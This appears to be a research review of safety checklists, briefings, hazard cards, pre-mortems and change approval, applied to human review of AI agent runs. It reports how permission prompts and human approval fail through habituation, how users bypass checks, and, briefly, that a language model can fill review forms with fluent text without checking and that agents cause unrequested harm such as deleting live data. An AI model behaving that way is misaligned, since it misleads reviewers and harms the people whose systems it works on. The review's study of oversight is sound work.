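South Carolina invited every hospital in the state to join a voluntary checklist programme. Harvard Gazette's *South Carolina hospitals see major drop in post surgical deaths* describes twelve steps, which included adapting the checklist to local conditions, trying it on a small scale, and watching and coaching teams as they used it. Fourteen hospitals, which performed nearly 40% of the state's inpatient surgery, finished the programme. Medical Xpress (2017) reports a 22% reduction in deaths, which reflects the gap between a fall of about 16% in those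 14 hospitals and a rise of about 6% in the other 44.

The two groups began with similar death rates, which makes the comparison more convincing. But the groups were self-selected. Relias Media's *Study surgical safety checklist can reduce 30 day mortality rates* notes that all 58 hospitals took part to some degree, so the comparison is between those that finished a demanding programme and those that did not. A hospital with stable management and willing surgeons is more likely to finish, and might have improved without the programme.

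In *Reducing Surgical Mortality in Scotland* (2019), Ramsay, Haynes and colleagues used an interrupted time series to test whether the trend in surgical deaths changed direction or speed when Scotland introduced the checklist between 2008 and 2010. The Herald reports a 36.6% fall in deaths since then, but the death rates it gives, 0.76% and 0.46%, are for a period that began eight years before the checklist was introduced. Deaths fell among surgical patients but not among medical patients in the same hospitals, according to Infection Control Today, so a general improvement in hospital care does not fully explain the change. The checklist was part of a national safety programme that included several other measures for surgery, and HealthDay (2019) attributes only part of the fall to the checklist.

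Some of the people who developed the checklist also helped evaluate it in South Carolina and Scotland. Their involvement doesn't make the results wrong, but more independent studies of supported programmes would be useful.

### Why the results differ

Surgery was becoming safer in many places before hospitals adopted the checklist. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* (Qaiser, Noman and colleagues, 2024) includes a later study of about 20,000 patients at Auckland City Hospital, one of the eight original sites. After the hospital adopted the list, patients spent an average of one more day alive and out of hospital in the 90 days after surgery. But outcomes had been improving from 2004 to 2013, both before and after adoption, so the difference in a simple before-and-after comparison could reflect a trend that was already under way.

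Hospitals also tend to introduce a checklist together with other reforms. *Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* (Mejia, Mendonça and colleagues, 2022) covers 8,139 patients over seven years at a large heart centre in São Paulo. As use of the centre's own checklist rose from zero to 100%, mortality fell from 8.22% to 3.13%. During those years the centre also began to present its results publicly every month, investigate the causes of deaths, and discuss when best to operate on emergency patients. Mortality had already dropped to 6.82% in the year before the checklist came into use. Mejia and colleagues accept that they can show an association but not a cause.

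The starting level of risk also matters. In the original eight-hospital study, deaths fell from 2.1% to 1.0% in the poorer countries. They fell from 0.9% to 0.6% in the richer ones, but that could have been chance. A team that often forgets antibiotics has more to gain from a reminder than one that rarely forgets them. Where deaths are already rare, a study also needs far more patients to detect the same proportional fall.

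de Jager and colleagues found a similar pattern. None of the studies from developed countries showed a significant fall in deaths, compared with three-quarters of those from developing countries. This contrast is a little too neat. One Dutch study of 25,513 patients did find a significant fall after adjusting for differences between patients, and the review predates the South Carolina and Scottish results.

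How a hospital adopts the checklist may matter as much as the checklist itself. From July 2010, Ontario's government required hospitals to report publicly how often they used it, and many adopted it quickly. Some ran their own training, but there was no common programme like South Carolina's. A public target gives managers a reason to make sure the form is completed, but no particular reason for surgeons to listen. The contrast between the two places is consistent with the idea that coaching matters but can't prove it, because Ontario's figures include reluctant hospitals, while South Carolina's 14 were the ones that persevered.

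### Ticking without checking

Hospitals usually measure use of the checklist from the completed form, which can greatly overstate how often surgical teams complete the checks. *Compliance with the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist* (Sibhatu, Taye and colleagues, 2022) cites research by Giles and colleagues in which 86% of checklists were complete according to patients' charts, but only 27% according to observers who watched the operations.

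Sibhatu and colleagues audited 1,603 patient charts from 172 hospitals and clinics in Ethiopia. The facilities had reported to the national database that 81% of their checklists were complete. The auditors found no checklist for a third of the operations, and 61% of the checklists they did find were complete and correct, so only 41% of all operations had a properly completed one. Even this figure may overstate how often teams used the checklist properly, because the auditors read the paperwork and did not watch the teams.

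The gap complicates studies that compare operations with and without a completed list. Sibhatu and colleagues report fewer deaths when teams complied, but a team rushing to save a dying patient is more likely to skip the form, so the patients without one may already have been in greater danger. Studies that compare everyone before adoption with everyone after it, as in Ontario, avoid this problem, but their results combine teams that had the conversation with teams that only signed.

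An Irish survey helps explain how staff can sign a checklist without having the conversation it calls for. *Surgical checklists* (O’Connor, Reddin and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 107 surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses at one hospital. In all three professions, the most common response to a statement that everyone stops and listens during the checklist was "strongly disagree". Yet respondents overwhelmingly agreed that the checklist improves safety and should be mandatory, so support for a check is evidently not enough to make people pay attention to it.

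Anaesthetists were often busy with the patient's breathing when the nurse began to read the checklist. O'Connor and colleagues suggest going through it before the patient is unconscious, when the anaesthetist is free and the patient can take part. Staff also complained about the three signatures the hospital required. O'Connor and colleagues propose that the surgeon and anaesthetist confirm aloud instead. They favour making one nurse responsible for starting the checklist, since people are less likely to act when they assume someone else will. But that nurse needs support from senior staff, because a junior colleague may find it hard to silence a surgeon.

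Use can also decline once the novelty wears off. O'Connor and colleagues cite a French hospital where checklist use fell from 88% to 76% of operations within the first year. Teams may also complete some parts of the checklist more often than others. Sibhatu and colleagues mention a Swiss hospital where teams completed the sign in and the time out in at least 96% of operations but the sign out in only 22%, mostly because key people had already left the room.

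Medical Xpress reports that Atul Gawande, the surgeon who led the checklist's development, accepts that it fails when teams treat it as a box to tick. This explanation is plausible, but if every disappointing result is attributed to poor use, no result could count against the checklist. A better test is to measure the quality of the team's conversation and see whether it predicts outcomes among similar patients.

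### What the systematic reviews conclude

de Jager and colleagues examined 25 studies. Complications fell significantly in ten of the 20 that measured them and rose significantly in one. Deaths fell significantly in four of 18 and rose in one. Only four studies had a control group from the same period, and many added team training to the list. In a British study with such a control group, complications rose from 21.5% to 26.8% in the department that received the list and training, while they fell slightly in the other department. de Jager and colleagues conclude that the list may reduce harm, but that general trends, other changes and a tendency to publish good news could explain many of the positive results.

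The newer review, by Qaiser and colleagues, is more favourable. It covers research published up to September 2022 and reports that deaths fell in 12 of 13 studies and complications in nine of ten. But it counts any fall, including those that could easily be due to chance. The Ontario study is one of the 12, although its researchers found no significant change. The count also gives a small study the same weight as a province-wide one.

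Sibhatu and colleagues cite a pooled analysis by White and colleagues (2021), in which checklist use was associated with 23% fewer deaths and 53% fewer infections in low- and middle-income countries. The reduction in deaths is smaller than in the first study, where deaths fell by nearly half, and the estimate still depends heavily on before-and-after comparisons.

The checklist probably reduces complications when teams use it properly, and the Norwegian trial is the best evidence for that. It may also prevent some deaths, especially where staff often miss basic steps, but a well-run hospital can't realistically expect it to halve deaths. Since the checklist takes only a few minutes, hospitals can reasonably use it despite the uncertainty. A risk review that takes an administrator an hour would need stronger evidence.

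### What carries over to agent runs

The forced pause carries over most easily to agent runs. In an operating room, someone has to persuade a busy team to stop, and the Irish survey suggests that this often fails. Software can block an agent run until someone has made a decision, but it can't make that person think. A reviewer who approves a plan while answering email is like the anaesthetist who is busy with the patient's breathing. The review request should arrive when the reviewer has time, and before the operator has promised the result to anyone.

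The operator of a high-stakes run could also name one person who must state the main danger in their own words before approving it, just as the surgeon has to describe the critical steps aloud. The administrator in the customer database example might say, "This deletes invoices we need for tax." That takes a few seconds, and someone who hasn't read what they are approving would find it harder than clicking a button. The surgical studies didn't test this version, so an organisation would have to check whether it works.

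The fixed list carries over less well to agent runs. Nearly every operation involves a patient's identity, a site, possible allergies and a risk of infection, so the same 19 items apply each time. Agent runs range from updating a web page to paying salaries. A list long enough to cover them all would be mostly irrelevant to any one run, and people would learn to skip through it. A short fixed list could cover the questions that do recur, such as whether the agent is connected to the live system and whether anyone has tested the backup, along with an open question about what is unusual this time.

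The items on a pre-run checklist should lead to an action. In the first study, wound infections fell at a hospital where many more patients began to receive antibiotics on time, and doctors already knew that antibiotics prevent infection. A similar item for an agent is "the account cannot delete records", which an administrator can test and fix on the spot, unlike a general question such as "Have you considered the risks?"

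Surgical teams also have knowledge that an agent's operator may lack. The anaesthetist has examined the patient, and the surgeon has probably done the operation many times. A lone reviewer who doesn't know the database can't reproduce the surgical team's conversation, however good the review form is.

Completed paperwork is even weaker evidence of checking for agents than for hospitals. A nurse who is short of time may leave a box empty, which at least shows that nobody checked, but a language model can fill in every box with fluent text in seconds. An organisation should ask for something that only a real check would produce, such as the log of a test restore from the backup. It could also observe a sample of reviews, because the gap between 86% and 27% was found only through observation.

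An organisation that plans to introduce risk reviews could run its own stepped-wedge trial at little extra cost by randomising the order in which its teams start. Serious harm would probably be too rare to use as the measure. In the earlier cost example, review cuts the chance of harm from 1% to 0.82%. A simple trial would need about 44,000 runs with review and 44,000 without for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and a stepped-wedge trial would normally need more. Few organisations have that many high-stakes runs. They could instead count more frequent events, such as restores from backup or actions outside the approved scope, though these are only a proxy for serious harm.

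## Pre-task briefings, hazard forms and software change approval

A surgical team goes through the same list before every operation, but an agent writes a new plan for each run. Its situation is closer to that of other kinds of work, where people prepare a new review for each job. The best results come from US veterans' hospitals, where deaths fell after operating-room staff learned to brief one another. The evidence for hazard forms, exercises in imagining failure, and approval boards is weaker or negative. Much of it concerns the hazards people noticed rather than the injuries they avoided, and noticing more hazards prevents injuries only if someone changes the plan.

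### Briefings in operating rooms

In 2006 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs the hospitals for US military veterans, began a national training programme for its surgical teams. Each hospital prepared for two months, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could train together. The course used methods adapted from aviation to teach staff to challenge one another about safety risks, hold a briefing before each operation, and discuss afterwards what had gone well or badly. Trainers then coached each hospital's team by telephone four times over the next year.

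The briefing covered more than the time out the hospitals already required. The team reviewed the main facts about the patient and what the operation would need, and the training encouraged everyone to speak up. Hospitals wrote their own checklists to guide the conversation, usually one for each specialty.

In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) analysed 182,409 operations over three years at 108 of these hospitals, comparing 74 that had the training with 34 that had not yet had it. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, deaths within 30 days fell by 18% in the trained hospitals, from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations, and by 7% in the others, from 15 to 14. The smaller fall could be due to chance. When Neily and colleagues matched hospitals with similar starting points, the decline was about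 50% greater in the trained group.

If the programme caused the whole difference, it saved roughly two lives per 1,000 operations. But the trained hospitals started with more deaths than the other group and ended at the same level, which could also happen if they had just had a bad year before the training. Matching makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. The order of training also wasn't random, because regional directors ranked the available dates by how ready their hospitals were. Hospitals that were ready for training may have been about to improve anyway.

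Each extra quarter a hospital had spent in the programme was associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations. Neily and colleagues also scored how widely each hospital used briefings and debriefings, on a four-level scale from none to every operation in every specialty. Each step up the scale was associated with 0.6 fewer deaths per 1,000. But the hospitals reported their own use, and nobody audited the reports. Neily and colleagues argue that false reports would only have made the effect harder to detect, which is true if the errors were random. A well-run hospital, though, might hold more briefings and also lose fewer patients for other reasons.

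Staff described several problems found during briefings. One patient was taking blood thinners, another still needed clearance from a heart specialist, and some operations lacked the right equipment or implants. Neily and colleagues did not count these hazards or estimate how many would have led to a death.

They think the briefing was a key part of the programme because it gave the team a last chance to correct a problem. The death rates aren't enough to confirm this, because the hospitals also received the training day, the coaching and the debriefings. The debriefings led staff to fix broken instruments and order spare sets. Two-thirds of the trained hospitals reported better overall efficiency and two-fifths said the first operation of the day started more promptly, so the briefings may have made up for some of the time they took.

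Young-Xu, Neily and Mills (2011), in *Association between implementation of a medical team training program and surgical morbidity*, found that complications also improved, but their data came from the same study, so this isn't independent support. *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, a systematic review, describes two other studies of team training that measured deaths. In one, by Forse and colleagues, the death rate fell from 2.7% to 1% within nine months of the training but rose to 1.5% a year later. In the other, Duclos and colleagues randomly assigned hospitals to training or no training. Deaths fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out either a large benefit or a substantial harm, so the trial neither supports nor refutes the veterans' study.

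A year of training and coaching that included briefings probably saved lives in the veterans' hospitals. That result doesn't depend on ideal practice, because all 74 hospitals count as trained, including any that held few briefings. An organisation that only adds an approval button to its agent would copy a small part of this programme, which may not be the part that reduced deaths.

### Take 5 cards

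Many construction, mining and energy companies ask workers to fill in a short risk assessment at the work site just before they start a job, often called a "Take 5" after the five minutes it should take. The worker ticks off general questions, such as whether the right protective equipment is at hand, then lists the job's hazards and the controls, or measures, that will keep each one in check. This is the closest equivalent in manual work to an agent that assesses the risks of its own plan. The person who will do the job writes the assessment, and usually nobody else reads it.

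Havinga, Shire and Rae (2022), in *Should We Cut the Cards?*, tested the practice at an Australian infrastructure project with about 80 workers, of whom 30 to 40 were on site each day. After observing normal work for three months, they arranged with managers to change the rules in stages. Workers first had to complete three cards a day, then could choose whether to use them, then had to stop using them, and finally could choose again. This let the researchers watch the same people do similar jobs with and without the cards.

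The rules changed the number of cards as intended. Workers normally handed in about 100 a month, but during the compulsory stage they handed in 101 a day. At five minutes each, that is more than eight hours of work a day across the site. When the cards were optional, workers handed in an average of about ten a day. Managers recorded none during the ban, although the researcher on site came across two cases.

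Havinga and colleagues worked out five ways in which a card might be useful and looked for signs of each.

| Possible benefit | What it would require | What the researchers found |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| A better plan for the job | Workers complete the card after seeing the site and before starting | Workers completed most cards before reaching the site, and no plan visibly changed because of one |
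| More attention to hazards during the job | Attention rises and falls with the use of cards | No difference between the stages on any measure |
| Learning about hazards over time | The card gives new information or feedback | The card asks whether the tools are suitable without saying which tools are |
| Information for managers | Workers write accurate cards and managers analyse them | Managers did not analyse them, and the cards were often inaccurate |
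| Proof that the company takes care | The record reflects how people worked | Workers used the cards mainly to protect themselves from blame |

The way workers filled in the cards explains much of this. One worker had completed a whole booklet in advance, and cards with future dates lay around the canteen. A truck driver wrote all three of the day's cards in the morning because his work hardly varied. One worker jokingly offered to do a card "blind". Sometimes one person completed the cards for a whole group while the others worked, and nobody in the group paid attention to what the cards contained.

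Workers also listed controls they never put in place and left out ones they used. Their descriptions were general enough to fit any site. An operator can check an agent's risk assessment for the same vagueness. If the assessment for the customer database would suit any other database equally well, the agent probably hasn't looked anything up.

Workers at the site did change their plans for other reasons. They went back for a different tool after seeing the job, or altered their approach after a comment from a colleague or supervisor. The researchers recorded these changes, so they would probably have noticed any that the cards had produced. This pattern also fits the hospital findings, since a colleague's remark, unlike a blank form, can contain something the worker didn't know.

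The evidence on attention is less convincing than it looks. Havinga and colleagues counted how often they saw dozens of behaviours and sorted the counts into five bands, the highest being "more than 50 times". Testing equipment and discussing the best way to do a task were in the top band for every contractor, both when the cards were compulsory and during the ban, so a further increase couldn't have shown up. Other behaviours, such as eating ice cream and calling a colleague "mate", have little to do with noticing a hazard.

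The study didn't compare injury rates either. With 80 workers and about six months, it would have had little chance of detecting a difference. Havinga and colleagues say they are confident the cards do not contribute to safety, but their evidence is that the cards lacked the effects through which they were expected to improve it. They also accept that the stages were too short to test whether the cards teach novices anything.

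### Cards as protection from blame

No worker said the cards made their own current job safer. Many thought the cards would help novices or people doing riskier jobs, but experienced workers said they had learned from mentors, and those doing the riskier jobs didn't find the cards useful either. Havinga and colleagues call this the "Not for Me" effect. It is a reason to be careful with staff surveys, because most staff can support a review that none of them finds helpful in their own work.

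Avoiding blame was a stronger motive. During the ban, one crew filled in cards anyway because they had not done the job before and wanted protection if it went wrong. After heavy pipes fell from a crane in a later incident involving the same crew, site management told them to complete a card. Workers also said that people commonly wrote or corrected cards after an accident and sometimes changed the scene to match.

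An agent review could produce the same behaviour. The person accountable for the run might ask the agent for a long list of risks just to have a record of considering them, rather than to reduce them. Havinga and colleagues recommend that accident investigators stop examining Take 5 records. For agent runs, that would mean losing useful evidence, because the approved plan shows whether a danger was visible beforehand. It would be better to let investigators use the plan to improve the review, but not treat a completed form as proof of care. The software should also lock the plan when the run starts, so that nobody can change it afterwards.

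### Whether better practice would rescue the form

Supporters of Take 5 often argue that workers who fill in a card in the canteen aren't doing a Take 5, so a study of them discredits only poor practice. Havinga and colleagues answer that conditions at their site were unusually favourable. The managers believed in the cards, the workers had helped to set the rules, the compulsory stage lasted only two weeks, and a researcher was watching. Workers still filled in the cards in advance. Havinga and colleagues also cite an eye-tracking experiment by Steijn and colleagues, in which fewer than half of the people looking for hazards in pictures used the questionnaire in front of them.

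This is a good answer for an organisation deciding whether to introduce such a form, because it will get the usual practice rather than the ideal. It is weaker as a general claim about written risk assessments. One trial at one site can't show that workers everywhere will misuse every form, and this form had obvious faults, such as the same 11 tick-box questions for every job.

Havinga and colleagues also point out that an organisation could enforce correct use of the card by requiring someone to sign it before work starts. They think this would turn the card into a permit, which companies already use for dangerous work but don't have enough supervisors to use for every job. A pre-execution risk review is closer to a permit than to a Take 5, since someone other than the agent decides and the software can hold the run until they do. The trial is therefore a reason to be wary of risk assessments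 that agents write and nobody reads, but it is much weaker evidence about reviews in which a database administrator can refuse a run.

### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a pre-mortem, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed badly and asks why. This is meant to draw more out of people than asking what might go wrong. *The premortem*, a summary of the research, sets out the steps that the psychologist Gary Klein described in 2007. After hearing the plan, each person independently writes down reasons for the failure, including those they would normally be too polite to mention. They take turns reading out one reason at a time until every reason has been listed, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

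In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software to help military planners organise air campaigns. During the pre-mortem, a member who had previously been silent pointed out that the program would run too slowly on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

The idea rests on an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The experiment did not assess the quality of the reasons. Klein's article nevertheless described the result as a 30% improvement in the ability to identify reasons correctly, and others have repeated the mistake. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, for example, describes it as a gain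 in accuracy. The distinction matters especially for language models, which can easily produce 30% more reasons, or ten times more, without identifying anything new.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) measured confidence instead. They gave 178 university students a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak and assigned each student to one of five conditions. According to *The premortem*, imagining that the plan had failed reduced confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons or only its cons. When the students then thought of solutions, confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

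Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students given a plan for responding to a security breach at a university. Students who imagined the plan failing lost more confidence than those who imagined it succeeding or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment with 43 students, groups and individuals did not differ significantly, which is mildly encouraging for an operator working alone.

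Lower confidence is an improvement only if the plan warrants it. Each of these experiments used a single plan, so none shows whether people became more doubtful about bad plans than about good ones. If a pre-mortem makes reviewers equally suspicious of both, it will raise the false alarm rate along with the hit rate. In the largest agent experiment, people who edited plans became less sure of them without getting better at telling which were flawed.

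A trial by Gallop and colleagues (2016), which *The premortem* describes in detail, did assess the quality of the reasons. The researchers randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six, and trained each team in either pre-mortems or ordinary brainstorming. Each team then had 45 minutes to find the risks in a plan to add a new type of fuse to a torpedo. The plan came from a real project, so the researchers knew which serious problems its original team had missed. A panel of senior academics scored the results.

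The pre-mortem teams found more risks that the panel considered creative and plausible, and proposed better changes to the plan. They were also more likely to identify the problems the real project had missed. This is the best evidence that the method helps people notice dangers that matter, although the trial had only about 20 teams. The trial ended with the revised plan, so it didn't test whether the fuse would have worked.

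### From a list of risks to a changed plan

Two other studies suggest that people often don't act on the risks they find. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams on a year-long project to make a computer game. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons their project might fail and 16.7 ways to prevent it. Excessive complexity was one of the main concerns, yet few teams scaled back their designs.

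Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer (2021), in *Problems with Premortems*, ran four online studies with 2,345 people. Participants predicted basketball or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals, or estimated how many word puzzles they could solve. Pre-mortems reduced their confidence, particularly compared with imagining success. But pre-mortems also led people to blame more of the imagined failure on things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and did not affect whether they acted to improve their results.

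These participants worked alone, and someone predicting a basketball score can't do much to change it. A team with control over its plan might respond better. Still, an operator could easily make the same error by listing a network failure or a software bug as the main danger and overlooking the vague request or the administrator's password. Asking directly which instruction or permission caused the imagined failure would help. For the customer database, an answer such as "We deleted invoices because nobody defined an old customer" shows what to change in the plan.

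Organisations that use pre-mortems tend to report only the risks they identified. EFCOG, a group of contractors that run US Department of Energy sites, reviewed 39 pre-mortems from almost eight years at the Savannah River nuclear site. The site credited the method with greatly improving its teams' ability to identify risks. That may well be right, but a count of risks doesn't show how many accidents or delays the teams avoided.

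A fair objection to calling pre-mortems useless is that the game developers did the exercise badly, since Klein's last step is to strengthen the plan. The torpedo trial supports this objection, because its teams had to recommend changes. Before approving an agent run, the reviewer could likewise check that each serious risk has led to a change in the plan or a written reason for accepting it.

### Approval boards for software changes

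Many large companies require someone outside the development team to approve changes to live software. The approver may be a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee that considers written requests. Of the practices in this section, this is the most like a pre-execution risk review, because an outsider must accept a description of a change to a computer system before the change is made.

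The main evidence comes from DORA, a research programme, now part of Google, that surveys software professionals. In *Accelerate* (2018), Forsgren, Humble and Kim compared teams that needed outside approval for every change with teams that needed it only for high-risk changes, relied on review by colleagues, or had no approval process. Teams that needed outside approval for every change took longer to put changes into use, released them less often, and took longer to restore service after a fault, but their share of failed changes was no lower. Requiring approval only for high-risk changes had no clear relationship with performance.

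This has two plausible explanations. A manager who reads a short request may not know the system well enough to foresee what the change will break. Changes waiting for approval also tend to pile up into larger releases, which are harder to test and repair. Agent runs could grow in the same way if operators combine tasks to avoid asking for approval for each one.

But the survey shows only an association. Companies with old, fragile systems may be more likely both to set up a board and to have failures. In that case, a board that prevented some failures could still appear to make no difference. Respondents also reported their own teams' performance. The researchers recruited many of them through professional networks, so the sample may not represent the industry.

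The survey's failure rate is also a poor guide to serious harm. It is the share of changes that damage a service and need a repair, so a ten-minute outage counts as much as the loss of a customer database. A board that stopped one disaster every few years would hardly change the rate. Unlike the pre-mortem research, the survey measured failures rather than hazards noticed, so it can't show whether boards missed the dangers or teams ignored the boards' objections.

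As with the hazard cards, most boards may be bad, and a good one might help. The survey combines good and bad boards, so it shows what a company can expect from having a board, not the best that a board could achieve. That is enough reason to reject outside approval as a default for every routine change, but not to reject review by a specialist who knows the system and looks only at dangerous changes.

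Forsgren, Humble and Kim recommend that a colleague on the same team review each change, with automated tests that reject faulty ones before release. The shop's database administrator is closer to such a colleague than to a distant committee. The shop could add the tests by having the agent archive customers on a copy of the database first, while a program checks that it archives no imported customers and nobody with an unspent balance. Light approval works for software teams partly because they can often reverse a bad release within minutes. An agent can't reverse a payment or the deletion of a record's only copy in this way, so the case for a separate decision before such actions is stronger than DORA's results alone would suggest.

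## Approval fatigue and its effect on reviewers

Requiring separate approval for an irreversible action helps only if the reviewer reads the request. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts, which ask them to approve individual actions. A careful reviewer would also accept nearly all requests if nearly all were harmless, so that figure alone doesn't prove careless review. A later experiment with planted commands provides much stronger evidence of a problem. Paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, even early in a session, and those who had already answered many prompts did worse.

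### Two reviewers who both accept 93%

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. A perfect reviewer would accept the 990 harmless ones, or 99%. Now suppose two reviewers each accept 930.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Harmful requests stopped | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Harmless requests stopped | 61 of 990 | 69 of 990 |
| Acceptance rate | 93% | 93% |
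| Hit rate | 90% | 10% |
| False alarm rate | 6.2% | 7.0% |

The careless reviewer does little better than someone who refuses 7% of requests at random. Most refusals are false alarms, so an organisation that tracks the rejection rate, as IMDA recommends, can't tell the two reviewers apart unless it also knows which requests were harmful.

Nobody knows the real share of harmful requests, but it is probably small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on the company's models, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Most irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer, do no harm. But permission prompts probably cover a riskier mix of actions than that sample.

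By August 2026, users were accepting 97% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Refusals had fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less careful, the agents may have improved, or the software may have started prompting for different actions. Neither figure includes actions that ran without a prompt, so people who got tired of the prompts and switched them off are no longer counted.

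### What users do as they gain experience

Anthropic found in its study of autonomy that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions.

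Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent, but do so by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but most interruptions had little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every command that starts with the name of a programming language, such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Trębacz and colleagues found that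 a sizable minority of Codex users at OpenAI had done the same.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't seem to be much more careful when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. Developers were most likely to approve access to the internet and outside tools without close review (36%) and least likely to do so when the agent wanted to read passwords and other sensitive files (21%).

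Among developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less careful approval than others for most types of action. The data are self-reported, and the sample doesn't represent all developers. Still, an organisation shouldn't assume that staff will read approval prompts because they work on dangerous systems or have had a briefing on agent accidents.

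The best evidence on how individual reviewers change over months comes from reviews of finished code. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on the code fell by 22% from a reviewer's earliest tenth of reviews to the latest tenth. Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

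Yu and colleagues think habit and a growing workload explain why some reviewers became more approving better than justified trust does, since those reviewers also wrote fewer comments. But better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. The study did not measure whether the agents' code improved, and Yu and colleagues accept that they can't establish the cause.

Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or a deadline, and software that treats it as evidence of trust could grant an agent permissions the user never meant to give.

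### A test with planted commands

To measure the hit rate directly, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did no damage.

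The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a hit rate of 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated reviewer, blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

The decline from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't account for most of the misses, because testers who had seen few prompts still approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. Some may not have understood the commands, and none had their own files at stake. A developer working on a real project has more to lose and might do better.

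Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, not the same people before and after they got tired. Those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked through quickly from the start. The 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous commands is also hard to interpret without the testers' refusal rate for harmless ones. Claude Code users in general refuse only 3% of prompts, which suggests the testers noticed some of the danger.

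A drop this large could make a review not worth doing. In the earlier cost example, each review would gain about $93 on net if the reviewer's hit rate were 17%, but lose $15 if it were 5%.

Adding the testers to auto mode would have caught only six more planted commands, about 5% of the 116 that auto mode let through. An organisation with reviewers like these gains little by asking them to approve every action that an automated reviewer has already passed. A database administrator who knows what the tables contain might catch errors that the model misses, but the experiment didn't include anyone with that knowledge.

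Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded each one for harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, counting it as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. The rate of serious harm was 6.3% in flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% in those with auto mode. This comes closer to measuring damage than most research on agents. But users chose their own mode, and some may prefer manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic published the results when it made auto mode the default, so independent replication would be valuable.

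### Habituation to repeated warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. Kirwan, Anderson, Vance and other researchers have studied it by showing people computer security warnings in a brain scanner. In *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects*, Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues (2020) describe how the brain's response to an image weakens as the image is repeated. This happens before any decision about the content, so a reviewer can look at a prompt without really taking it in.

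Earlier experiments had lasted a single session, but Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, scanned people's brains over five days and found that habituation persisted across the working week. Eye tracking gave similar results and is a cheaper way to study the effect. *Harnessing the Challenges and Solutions to Improve Security Warnings*, a review of the research, describes a study in which the time people spent on a message dropped from about 15 seconds to two seconds after three exposures.

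As people pay less attention to repeated warnings, they also heed them less often. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) describes a three-week field experiment in which people saw warnings about the permissions that mobile apps requested. The share who heeded the warnings fell substantially. By the end, it was 55% among people who always saw the same design, according to the Fox School of Business' *Tuning out security warnings*.

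People don't ignore every warning, however. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown to people during ordinary web browsing. Firefox users continued past only a tenth of warnings about malicious software and fake websites, and Chrome users past a quarter. Firefox users continued past a third of warnings about insecure connections.

A browser warning appears when the software detects a specific sign of danger, whereas a permission prompt usually appears because an action belongs to a broad class, such as running a command, in which most actions are fine. Users who learn from experience that these prompts rarely matter are right. The browser results suggest that people could take an agent's requests more seriously if they appeared only for actions that looked wrong.

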